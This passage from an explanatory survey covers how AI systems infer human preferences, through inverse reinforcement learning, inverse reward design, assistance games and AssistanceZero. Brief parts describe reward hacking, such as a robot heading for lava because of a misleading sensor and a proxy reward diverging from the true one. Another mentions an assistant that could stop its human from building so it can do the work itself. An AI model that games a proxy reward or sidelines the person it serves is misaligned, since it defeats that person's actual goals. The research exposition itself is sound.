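When several hypotheses fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. In any pair that fits H, applying the planner to the reward function yields her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The rational, indifferent and anti-rational pairs add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The sensible pair is probably longer, because it also has to record the strength of each of H's biases.

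This last step is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements about what counts as irrational differ between cultures, and even in one person from one moment to the next. Another part of their argument doesn't need the conjecture. Whatever the right planner and rewards are, reversing the sign of both gives another pair that fits H's behaviour. This makes the program barely longer in any reasonable programming language, so R cannot use simplicity to determine whether H wants something or its opposite. Without further assumptions, whatever R does, some reward function that fits H's behaviour gives R at least half of the largest possible loss.

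Spizzirri reaches a similar conclusion from David Hume's claim that no set of facts implies what ought to be. A person may choose one option over another out of deep commitment, whim, conformity or misunderstanding, or to influence the system.

### How wrong can the model of H be?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. R needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. A very weak one, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to exclude the anti-rational H. But it doesn't settle whether H values scrolling or can't stop, and R's help could matter in a case like that.

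Some researchers draw stronger assumptions from psychology. They model people as short-sighted, or as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer these biases along with the preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows a person's foresight to vary from one state to another.

Any such model will be somewhat wrong, so R's designers need to know how much error R can tolerate. Skalse and Abate work this out for the standard models, again with unlimited data. If R assumes that H is optimal, they find no kind of error that is safe. If R assumes noisy choice but has the wrong β, the inferred rewards are wrong only in scale and still rank every policy correctly. The scale does matter if R has to weigh H's wishes against someone else's. (β mattered more in the vacuum example because R had only one observation and had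 fixed the strength of both preferences at 1.)

R can also find the best policy when H errs in other ways, as long as she takes the best action in every state more often than any other. If she really values sleep, her scrolling breaks this condition, because she takes the worse action on most nights. R will then conclude that she prefers her phone.

The noisy-choice model offers no guarantee if R is even slightly wrong about H's discount rate or how her environment works. This is a serious limitation because most methods assume a constant discount factor, and there is much evidence that people don't have one. But this is a worst-case result, and a sensible prior would make it unlikely that H values a late bus at −895. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of human psychology led to large errors in the inferred rewards and a more accurate model led to smaller ones, so improving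 the model is still worthwhile.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more encouraging result for a narrower kind of error, in which H acts exactly like a noisy chooser whose rewards are close to her true ones. She might do this if she were slightly mistaken about the task. The rewards R learns then carry over to new environments about as well as H's own behaviour does. The proof does not cover people who always take the best action, because R relies on H's noise to identify her rewards.

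### Looking beyond actions

R might also learn from how H reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his manner that he will. R could tell which is true if it could see her reasoning and knew what the parts of that reasoning stood for, which is the grounding problem again.

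In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in the mental models people use when they imagine an outcome and label it good or bad. This is itself an assumption about what a preference is. He also warns that people have no preferences about some situations because they have never considered them, so R would have nothing to infer there.

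A more practical option is to ask H. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is about targeted questions for rewards that the evidence leaves underspecified, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is about using targeted explanations to correct misaligned rewards. If H says over breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed earlier, R has some reason to treat the scrolling as a mistake. But what she says is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. R has to assume that she usually means what she says, and that her view at breakfast counts for more than her view at midnight.

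### Settling for part of the answer

R may not need the whole reward function. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this idea to an agent's beliefs, which behaviour also fails to determine. It examines which actions remain possible in new circumstances, given everything the agent has done so far, without trying to identify those beliefs.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees of this kind for people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. If H's average loss, compared with always watching her favourite genre, shrinks towards zero as she learns, R can assume that her favourite is the genre she chose last. Its recommendations will then lose little more in total than her own exploring does. But no method can guarantee to recover how much she likes the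 other genres, because once she has settled on thrillers, she has no reason to reveal whether she prefers comedies to documentaries.

If her choices stay noisy and β is known, R can estimate all her rewards, up to a constant, from how often she picks each genre. Knowing only that thrillers are her favourite is enough for a service until it runs out of them and has to choose among the other genres.

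## How does inverse reward design interpret a flawed written objective?

Writing a reward function is also one of H's actions, so R can treat the function as evidence of what she wants rather than as the definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for doing this. An engineer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour in them, so it is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but poor evidence of what she wants in others.

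In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. She expects the robot to meet only lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that covers only those. If the robot comes across lava and follows the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues had already defined the engineer's task as the reward design problem. It has four parts: a true reward function, a model of the world (a Markov decision process without rewards), the set of proxy reward functions she could write, and a model of how the agent will behave given each proxy. She tries to write the proxy that leads the agent to earn the most true reward. Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which may do better with a proxy than with the true reward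 function, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study designers who write something other than the true reward function by mistake.

In inverse reward design, R has to infer the true reward function from the proxy H wrote, the world she wrote it for, the other proxies she could have written, and how she expected R to respond to each.

### From the proxy to a posterior

Inverse reward design describes each trajectory by its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells it crosses. The true objective gives each feature a weight, and θ is the list of those weights. H's written objective uses her own list, w. Let F(w) be the average feature counts that R would produce in the training environment M if it optimised w. The true value of that behaviour is θ·F(w), the sum of each true weight times its average count.

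The model assumes that H is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training has a high true value. This is the noisy-choice model again, with proxies as the options:

P(w | θ, M) = exp(β θ·F(w)) ÷ Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β θ·F(w′)) over every proxy w′ that H could have written, and β now measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives R's posterior:

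P(θ | w, M) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·F(w)) ÷ Z(θ)

Suppose the training map has two paths to the target. The short one takes 6 steps, 4 of them across grass, and the long one takes 10 steps, all on dirt. Each step costs 1. R thinks the true penalty for a grass cell is equally likely to be 0, 3 or 5, and H could write any of these. She writes 3, which sends R down the long path. With β = 1:

| True grass penalty | Value of short path | Value of long path | Chance that H writes 3 | R's posterior |
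|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −10 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | −18 | −10 | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | −26 | −10 | 50% | 49% |

R is now almost sure that H minds grass. But it considers a penalty of 5 about as likely as the 3 she wrote, because both produce the same behaviour in training.

All of this information comes from Z. The long path crosses no grass, so its true value is −10 in every row. R learns only by comparing that value with what H would have got by writing 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all are red, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

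Z also makes the method computationally demanding. With 20 features and ten possible weights for each, H could write 10²⁰ proxies, and R has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave under that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a random sample of proxies and sums over only those. The second replaces the sum over proxies with one over all the trajectories R could take in training, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. R works out how it would behave in training under H's proxy, treats that behaviour as if H had demonstrated it β times, and infers her rewards from the demonstrations. The better R thinks H is at writing reward functions, the larger β is.

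### Lava, gold and the worst case

Since the training map contains no lava, every proxy leads to a lava count of zero. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the formula, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose that prior gives −10, 0 and +10 equal odds. On a new map, R can take 6 steps, one of them through lava, or go round in 10 steps on dirt:

| Lava weight | Through the lava | Round it |
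|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

If R maximises expected reward, it goes through the lava, just as it would if it took H's function literally. As in inverse reinforcement learning, maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average reward function, so R's uncertainty about the weights doesn't affect its choice of path. R goes around the lava if it instead chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward.

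The caution therefore comes from the planning rule, but it also depends on the posterior leaving the lava weight uncertain. If the weight were known to be 0, even worst-case planning would send R through the lava. A more pessimistic prior could also make R cautious. With probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the average lava weight is −5, going through is worth −11, and R goes round even if it maximises expected reward.

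*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards learned from demonstrations, on a grid with one tile of unknown reward. A robot that plans with the average reward crosses the tile, because crossing scores 8.0 and going round scores 5.2. When the robot plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the score for crossing falls to 2.7, so the robot goes round.

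Worst-case planning makes R avoid anything unfamiliar, whether it is good or bad. If the unknown cell contains a pot of gold, R's table is the same and R walks around the gold, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Detours also make paths longer, so *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) assesses robots on path length as well as the risk they take.

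A less obvious problem is that the choice made by worst-case planning can change with each feature's zero point. Suppose R can set a room to 21 or 22 degrees, and is uncertain whether each extra degree is worth +1 or −1 to H. If R measures temperature from 20 degrees, the worst-case rewards are −1 for 21 degrees and −2 for 22, so it chooses 21. If it measures from 23, they are −2 and −1, so it chooses 22. Maximizing expected reward avoids this problem, because moving the zero point changes both options' expected rewards by the same amount.

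Worst-case planning therefore needs a reference point. If the starting state's reward is set to zero, R tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the reward for the average feature counts from training is set to zero, R tends to do what it would have done in training. The second choice worked best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments. They suggest this is because R could usually find a path like the ones in training, and they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

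R can choose the worst-case weights once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. In practice, R plans with a limited number of weight vectors sampled from its posterior. If it chooses once, it needs a single vector that gives low reward to every dangerous terrain. If it chooses at each step, it can use a different vector for each terrain. Choosing at each step is more conservative, and it was much more reliable in the paper's tests.

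### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared a robot that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with one that took the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which each touched lava.

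In the two easier versions, the robot has features that identify the terrain. One is the lava case above. The other tests reward hacking and gives the robot two sensors whose readings always match in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A literal robot that relies on the second sensor may head for the lava. But nothing in training shows which sensor H's true objective depends on, so the cautious robot heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

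The two harder versions have no feature for lava. The robot observes 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depends on the terrain. The proxy reward is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers use 1,000 examples of these terrains to fit a linear function from the raw numbers to the rewards. In the other, they train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assign the rewards to its outputs.

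Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both easier versions, and the results with raw observations were much the same. All methods did much worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, so it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target. Its outputs are also not a linear function of the raw numbers, which makes the inference harder.

The experiment shows that a robot can avoid a hazard that nobody described to it. But the experiment measured only caution, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. No real designers took part, and in the easier versions the researchers chose the proxies at random.

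### Getting better evidence from H

R would need less caution if it could find out more. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), R asks H a series of small questions instead of relying on one finished function. Suppose H wants an assistant to buy cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first function counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wanted. But she has forgotten about overnight flights, so next time it buys one.

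Her finished function shows only that the $7 flight was the best on the list. To learn more, R asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. With one, R would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wanted, but her choice of the second function shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

Such comparisons between inferior options can reveal much more than H's choice of the best one. If H always answers correctly, picking the best of ten functions has ten possible results, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete order, which has 3,628,800 possibilities. R asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is R's uncertainty about H's answer minus the part caused by H's unreliability.

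Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated people, using one task about flights and another on a grid of hot and cold objects. A choice among all the functions gave R more information at first, but after as few as five small questions, R did better in new environments than it did with the full choice. This held even when R picked the questions at random, and picking them for their information gain worked much better. R planned with its average estimate in these tests, so the improvement came from a better estimate of the objective, not from caution.

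These questions still reveal nothing about lava if the training environment has none. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes environments where H's current reward function is likely to need revision, and asks her for a reward function there. She could then see what her robot does near lava before she deploys it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for gaps in demonstrations instead. If people always hold a coffee cup upright but carry it past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot asks for new demonstrations in which they pay attention to the laptop. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations with this guidance than without it.

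H may also find it easier to write several reward functions than one. Engineers often fix a function for one environment and find that they have broken it for another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate function for each environment, then multiply the evidence together:

P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × P(w₁ | θ, M₁) × P(w₂ | θ, M₂) × …

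On the first map above, H's function made R take 4 extra steps to avoid 4 grass cells, so a grass cell is worse than one step. Suppose her function for a second map makes R cross one grass cell to save 4 steps. The grass penalty is then probably between 1 and 4 steps, even if the numbers she wrote for the two maps contradict each other.

Ratner and colleagues had 30 people write rewards for grid worlds and 60 write them for a simulated robot arm. On average, writing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time than writing one for all of them. The resulting plans also had 69.8 per cent less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best plan) in environments the participants hadn't seen. In further tests, the method worked best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. The time saving was significant with five environments,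 but not with three, seven or nine. Participants could see the target trajectory, so the study tested how well they could express a goal rather than decide on one.

### What R assumes about H

The protection against lava depends on lava being absent from training. Suppose the training map includes grass, which H minds, but she overlooks it and writes a penalty of 0. R then takes the short path in training. According to the model, H would almost certainly have noticed and corrected this if she minded grass, so R becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure that she doesn't. Inverse reward design can therefore make R overconfident about things H overlooked in training, although it helps with things that were absent from it.

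Writing several functions could make this worse. The formula treats H's mistakes as independent, so if she has the same blind spot in five environments, R counts it as five pieces of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and suggest models that allow for systematic bias. R also needs a record of which environments H had in mind, and an engineer may never have made one.

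The true reward function, or a close approximation, must also be among the possibilities R considers. If R described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what H wants. Mindermann and colleagues show that when the true reward depended on combinations of features but R assumed a simple weighted sum, R became confident and still did badly in new environments. When R allowed for combinations, it could learn hundreds of them from questions about simple weighted sums, because R learns from the behaviour each function produces, not from the function's weights.

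Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning but do without a model of the designer. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. R then chooses the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with this. If the reference policy scores 0 and both rewards are in standard deviations, that worst case is

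r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

Here p is the policy's proxy return and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. If p = 1, D = 2 and r = 0.9, the policy beats the reference by at least 0.46. If r is 0.4 instead, it could be up to 0.52 worse. In states the reference policy never visits, there is no limit to how bad the true reward could be, so R has reason to avoid lava here too.

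In tests that included traffic control, insulin dosing and training a language model, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that only penalises departures from the reference policy. To limit excessive caution, Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. R still needs a value for r, so they tried several in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

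### Rewards written by language models

In recent work, the designer is often a language model. Most of this work addresses the original reward design problem, not its inverse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the abbreviation IRD to mean iterative reward design, the process of designing rewards by trial and error, often with language models. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write small pieces of reward code, combine them in a weighted sum, and keep the pieces that help. Their definition of the problem includes a fitness function that scores the finished policy. This suits tasks such as making a simulated robot run, where engineers can measure success directly. *RDA* (2026) starts from an instruction in text or video, but it also needs a function that scores the result. If nobody can write down the true objective, such a function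 is another proxy.

Language models also make mistakes when they design reward functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate function fails, so finding a good one takes several runs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how rewards designed by language models become misspecified and uses diagnostics from training to flag the problems.

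*RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats each generated reward as a hypothesis, which is close to the idea behind inverse reward design. It makes copies of a partly trained robot, trains each briefly on a different reward, and compares them on a common measure of success. The comparison was unreliable until later in training, when the robot had become more competent. It shows which reward is most useful for training at that point, but not what the person who asked for the reward wanted.

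A more detailed request may not be enough either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had a language model write a very detailed description of a true reward function from its code. A language model then wrote a new reward function from that description. In an insulin task that prioritised the patient's health, the rank correlation between the new function and the true one was only 0.21, where 1 means that both rank all trajectories the same way.

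Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then gave the same description to a language model, had it choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and fitted the reward weights to its choices. The correlation rose to 0.84. This method did better in nearly all their comparisons, though not in one of the traffic tasks. As in active inverse reward design, choices between specific alternatives revealed trade-offs that a directly written function had missed. The choices in these experiments came from language models or from the true reward function. It is still unclear whether people could choose as well, since some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible.

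## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning define alignment?

In most of the methods so far, H acts or writes something first, and R then infers what she wanted. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) puts both in one game, so H can choose her actions with R's learning in mind, and R can start helping while it is still unsure what she wants. Later papers call this an assistance game. In their 2016 paper introducing CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose it as a formal definition of the alignment problem.

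### One reward function, known to one player

An assistance game has seven parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to H and to R |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions |
| Θ | The possible values of θ |
| r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players receive for a step |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probability of each starting state and θ, known to both players |
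| γ | The discount factor |

Chance first draws a starting state and a θ from P₀. H sees θ and R doesn't. At each step both players see the state, choose an action, receive the same reward and see what the other did. H's policy may depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while R's may depend only on what has happened. The solution is the pair of policies (π_H, π_R) that maximises

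E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where the average covers every θ in proportion to its prior probability. No term in this sum rewards teaching or learning. But H earns more if R understands her, and so does R, so both have a reason to spend effort on it.

Throughout the game, R aims to earn reward for H, and what it learns about θ changes only how it pursues that aim. R does not adopt H's reward function as its own. If it watches H in the morning, it can infer that she wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. R has no such desires, so the only source of misalignment in the model is that R doesn't know θ.

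"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also criticizes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for treating the human, H, as an expert who does the task while the robot, R, watches. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would show R where she keeps the spare coffee and warn it about leaving the pot on the hotplate, and R might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

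### What R has to remember

What R should believe depends on H's policy, and H's best policy depends on what R believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this circularity by imagining a coordinator who plans for both players before H learns θ. At each step, the coordinator gives R an action and gives H a rule for what to do under each possible θ. The coordinator cannot see θ, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting when part of the state is hidden. Their first theorem is that every assistance game reduces to such a problem, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For example, if the floor has two states and the penalty for noise has three possible values, the POMDP has six hidden states.

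It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and R's posterior over θ. R can discard its record of H's past actions if it has updated its belief correctly. In general, cooperative games in which each player has private information can take doubly exponential time to solve. This one is easier because the only private information is H's knowledge of θ.

The coordinator's problem is still very large. If H has five actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) rules for choosing H's action from θ. With five actions for R, that makes about 49 million choices at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) remove most of these choices in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because H has full information, the planner can work out her best action for each θ once it has fixed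 how R would respond. It then has to search only R's five actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. Their method also allows H to make mistakes, as long as R knows how the probability of each of her actions depends on that action's value.

### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game about office supplies. H chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each while R watches. R then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each on its own. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and R starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

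Suppose θ is 0.49, so H likes staples very slightly better. An expert who thought only about her own turn would make two staples. If R assumes that she is such an expert, this is what follows from each choice:

| H makes | Value to H | What R infers | R makes | Value to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

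H gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each, and gains 4.1 on R's. More generally, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. Learning that H behaves this way doesn't change R's best replies, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

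This proves the paper's third theorem, that expert demonstration may not be H's best response to a robot that expects it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is R's best response to an expert, but H then has a reason to stop acting like one. The pair's average gain in this game is small, from about 69.0 to 69.3 over all values of θ, because R was already making the right choice for most of them.

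Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. H steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. R then starts from a random square and has to collect reward by itself. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so R learns where that is and little else. An instructive demonstrator chooses the path τ that maximises

(true reward of τ) − η × ‖(feature counts R should see) − (feature counts of τ)‖²

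The second term makes the path representative of everything H values, and η sets that term's weight. In one example, the instructive path visits both areas of high reward.

The experiment used 500 random reward functions, with 3 and with 10 features. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including the reward that R lost through not knowing θ. A program played H, so the experiment shows how much teaching could help, but not whether people teach this way. R also learned best when it expected H to be moderately reliable. If R expects H to act perfectly, many values of θ lead to the same path, so H cannot show R which value is hers.

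### Actions as messages

A person who chooses her actions partly for what they reveal is behaving pedagogically, and a robot that takes this into account is interpreting them pragmatically. These terms come from research on how people teach and talk. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combine them with the noisy-choice model. If b is R's current belief about θ, H's choice and R's update are

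P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

new b(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, Q includes how R will behave after seeing H's action. This makes the definition circular, because Q depends on how R interprets the action, which in turn depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for values that satisfy both equations at once, working backwards from the last step of the game.

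In their example, H wants soup, but R believes that she wants salad. At her second turn, H waits instead of chopping spinach. A pragmatic R reasons that someone who wanted salad would have corrected its doubts by adding spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup. A literal R, which assumes that H acts as if it already knew the recipe, sees the same actions and fails to work this out. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often in simulation:

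| How reliable H is | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic H and pragmatic R |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

There may be more than one such equilibrium. Suppose H can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that each button requests the object of the same color, but the reverse works just as well if both players expect it. An R that follows the reverse convention is perfectly aligned with an H who shares it, but always wrong with an H who follows the obvious one. Alignment in an assistance game is therefore a property of the pair, and nobody can tell from R's policy alone whether R is aligned. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on obvious conventions, and leave it to later work to build this into robots.

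### A ceiling on what a passive learner can believe

Sometimes a literal R cannot find out what H wants, however carefully H acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and H and R will each add one more. H wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

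A literal R reads H's move as if she were building alone. If she wants the low shape, she must add a block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she could add either block first, so she adds the side block half the time. Let b be R's prior probability that she wants the low shape. After it sees her add a block at the side, its posterior is

b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this is only one third, so R still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape and puts its block on top. If H puts her own block on top instead, R becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. She gets the tall shape whatever she does, and the same happens whenever b is below one third. Assuming that H is more reliable doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she never errs. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. It arises whenever every action that is best for one goal is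 also among the best for another.

The ceiling disappears if H thinks about R's reply and R knows that she does. Let each correct block score 1 and each wrong one −1, and let H expect a literal R that picks the better reply most of the time but not always. With b = 0.2 and a reliability of 1 for R, her expected scores are:

| What H wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
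| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

An H who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start at the top, since that removes R's doubt. A pragmatic R that knows this can therefore be certain, after a single block at the side, that H wants the low shape. The argument depends on H imagining that R could make errors. If she expected a literal R that never slipped, both moves would certainly give her the tall shape, and she would have no reason to prefer either. The more reliable she expects R to be, the smaller the difference she has to notice between the two moves.

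Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of H and R reasoning about each other is enough here to find a pair of policies that is optimal for the whole game, if the game is "action-separable". This means that no action is a best signal for two different goals, and that H loses nothing by signalling any goal. An algorithm can check this condition and find the policies in time proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|.

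The condition is demanding because H needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The office-supplies game fails it because H has three actions and θ can take infinitely many values. Most attempts to convey something as detailed as a person's values in one move would fail it too. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work games in which each action only narrows down the goal.

### What if H isn't teaching?

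A pragmatic R takes a risk, because H may not be sending signals at all. In the building game with b = 0.2, suppose that an H who isn't signalling picks at random between equally good moves. The pair builds the right shape this often:

| | H signals | H just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic R | 100% | 60% |
| Literal R | 80% | 80% |

The pragmatic R does badly in the second column because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, which R interprets as a firm request for the low shape.

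Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four pairings of H and R rank in the same order in every game with a shared reward. A pragmatic R with a teaching H does at least as well as a literal R with a teaching H, which does at least as well as a literal R with a literal H, which does at least as well as a pragmatic R with a literal H. The first comparison holds because the pragmatic R is by definition the best response to a teaching H, the second because a teaching H by definition does no worse with a literal R than a literal H does, and the third because the literal R is by definition the best response to a literal H. Designers who are wrong about H therefore do less harm by assuming she is literal than by assuming she is teaching.

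Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with tiles in three colours, each either safe or dangerous. Half only collected points. The other half knew that a learner would watch their path and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic R did worse with the first group than a literal R did with the second. But the pragmatic R was also slightly less accurate than the literal R with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. This was probably because people vary in how much they teach, but letting R estimate this for each person made no difference. Milli and Dragan also found that a model which predicts people's actions better can make R's inferences about their goals worse.

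Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic R gives H more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This is true in the building game, where H can get any shape from a pragmatic R by choosing the right move, but no move gets her the low shape from a literal R. She has to know which move to choose, however, so the argument is stronger for people who have had time to learn how their robot interprets their actions than for first-time users.

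### From a few recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, H has to build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only H can see the plan. Each block that either player places or removes scores 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the building further from it.

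When trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, R learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding R only for its own blocks, which helped a little, but they warn that R might then stop H from building so that it could do the work itself, an incentive that a shared reward doesn't create.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search needs to know what each move is worth and what the other player will do next, and both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the plan and H's next action from what has happened so far, and uses those predictions in the search. With a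 simulated H and plans that R had not seen in training, the results were:

| Assistant | H's building actions | House completed | Share built by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 71% | – |
| PPO | 203 | 72% | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

The assistant's performance depended heavily on which simulated person it was trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, and the two that chose actions purely to maximise reward were poor at predicting real players and produced the worst assistants. The best combined planning with imitation of five people the researchers had recorded building houses. An assistant trained with one of these reduced the number of actions H took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241. Developers use a similar method when they first fine-tune language models on example answers.

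Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

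This is good evidence that R can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about θ. It is weaker evidence about human values, because θ was a plan on the player's screen and a program could count every correct block. Laidlaw and colleagues also held the simulated person's policy fixed while they trained R, so they optimised only R's half of the pair. They suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and a written task as θ. One model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge's verdict would be a proxy for what the user wanted.

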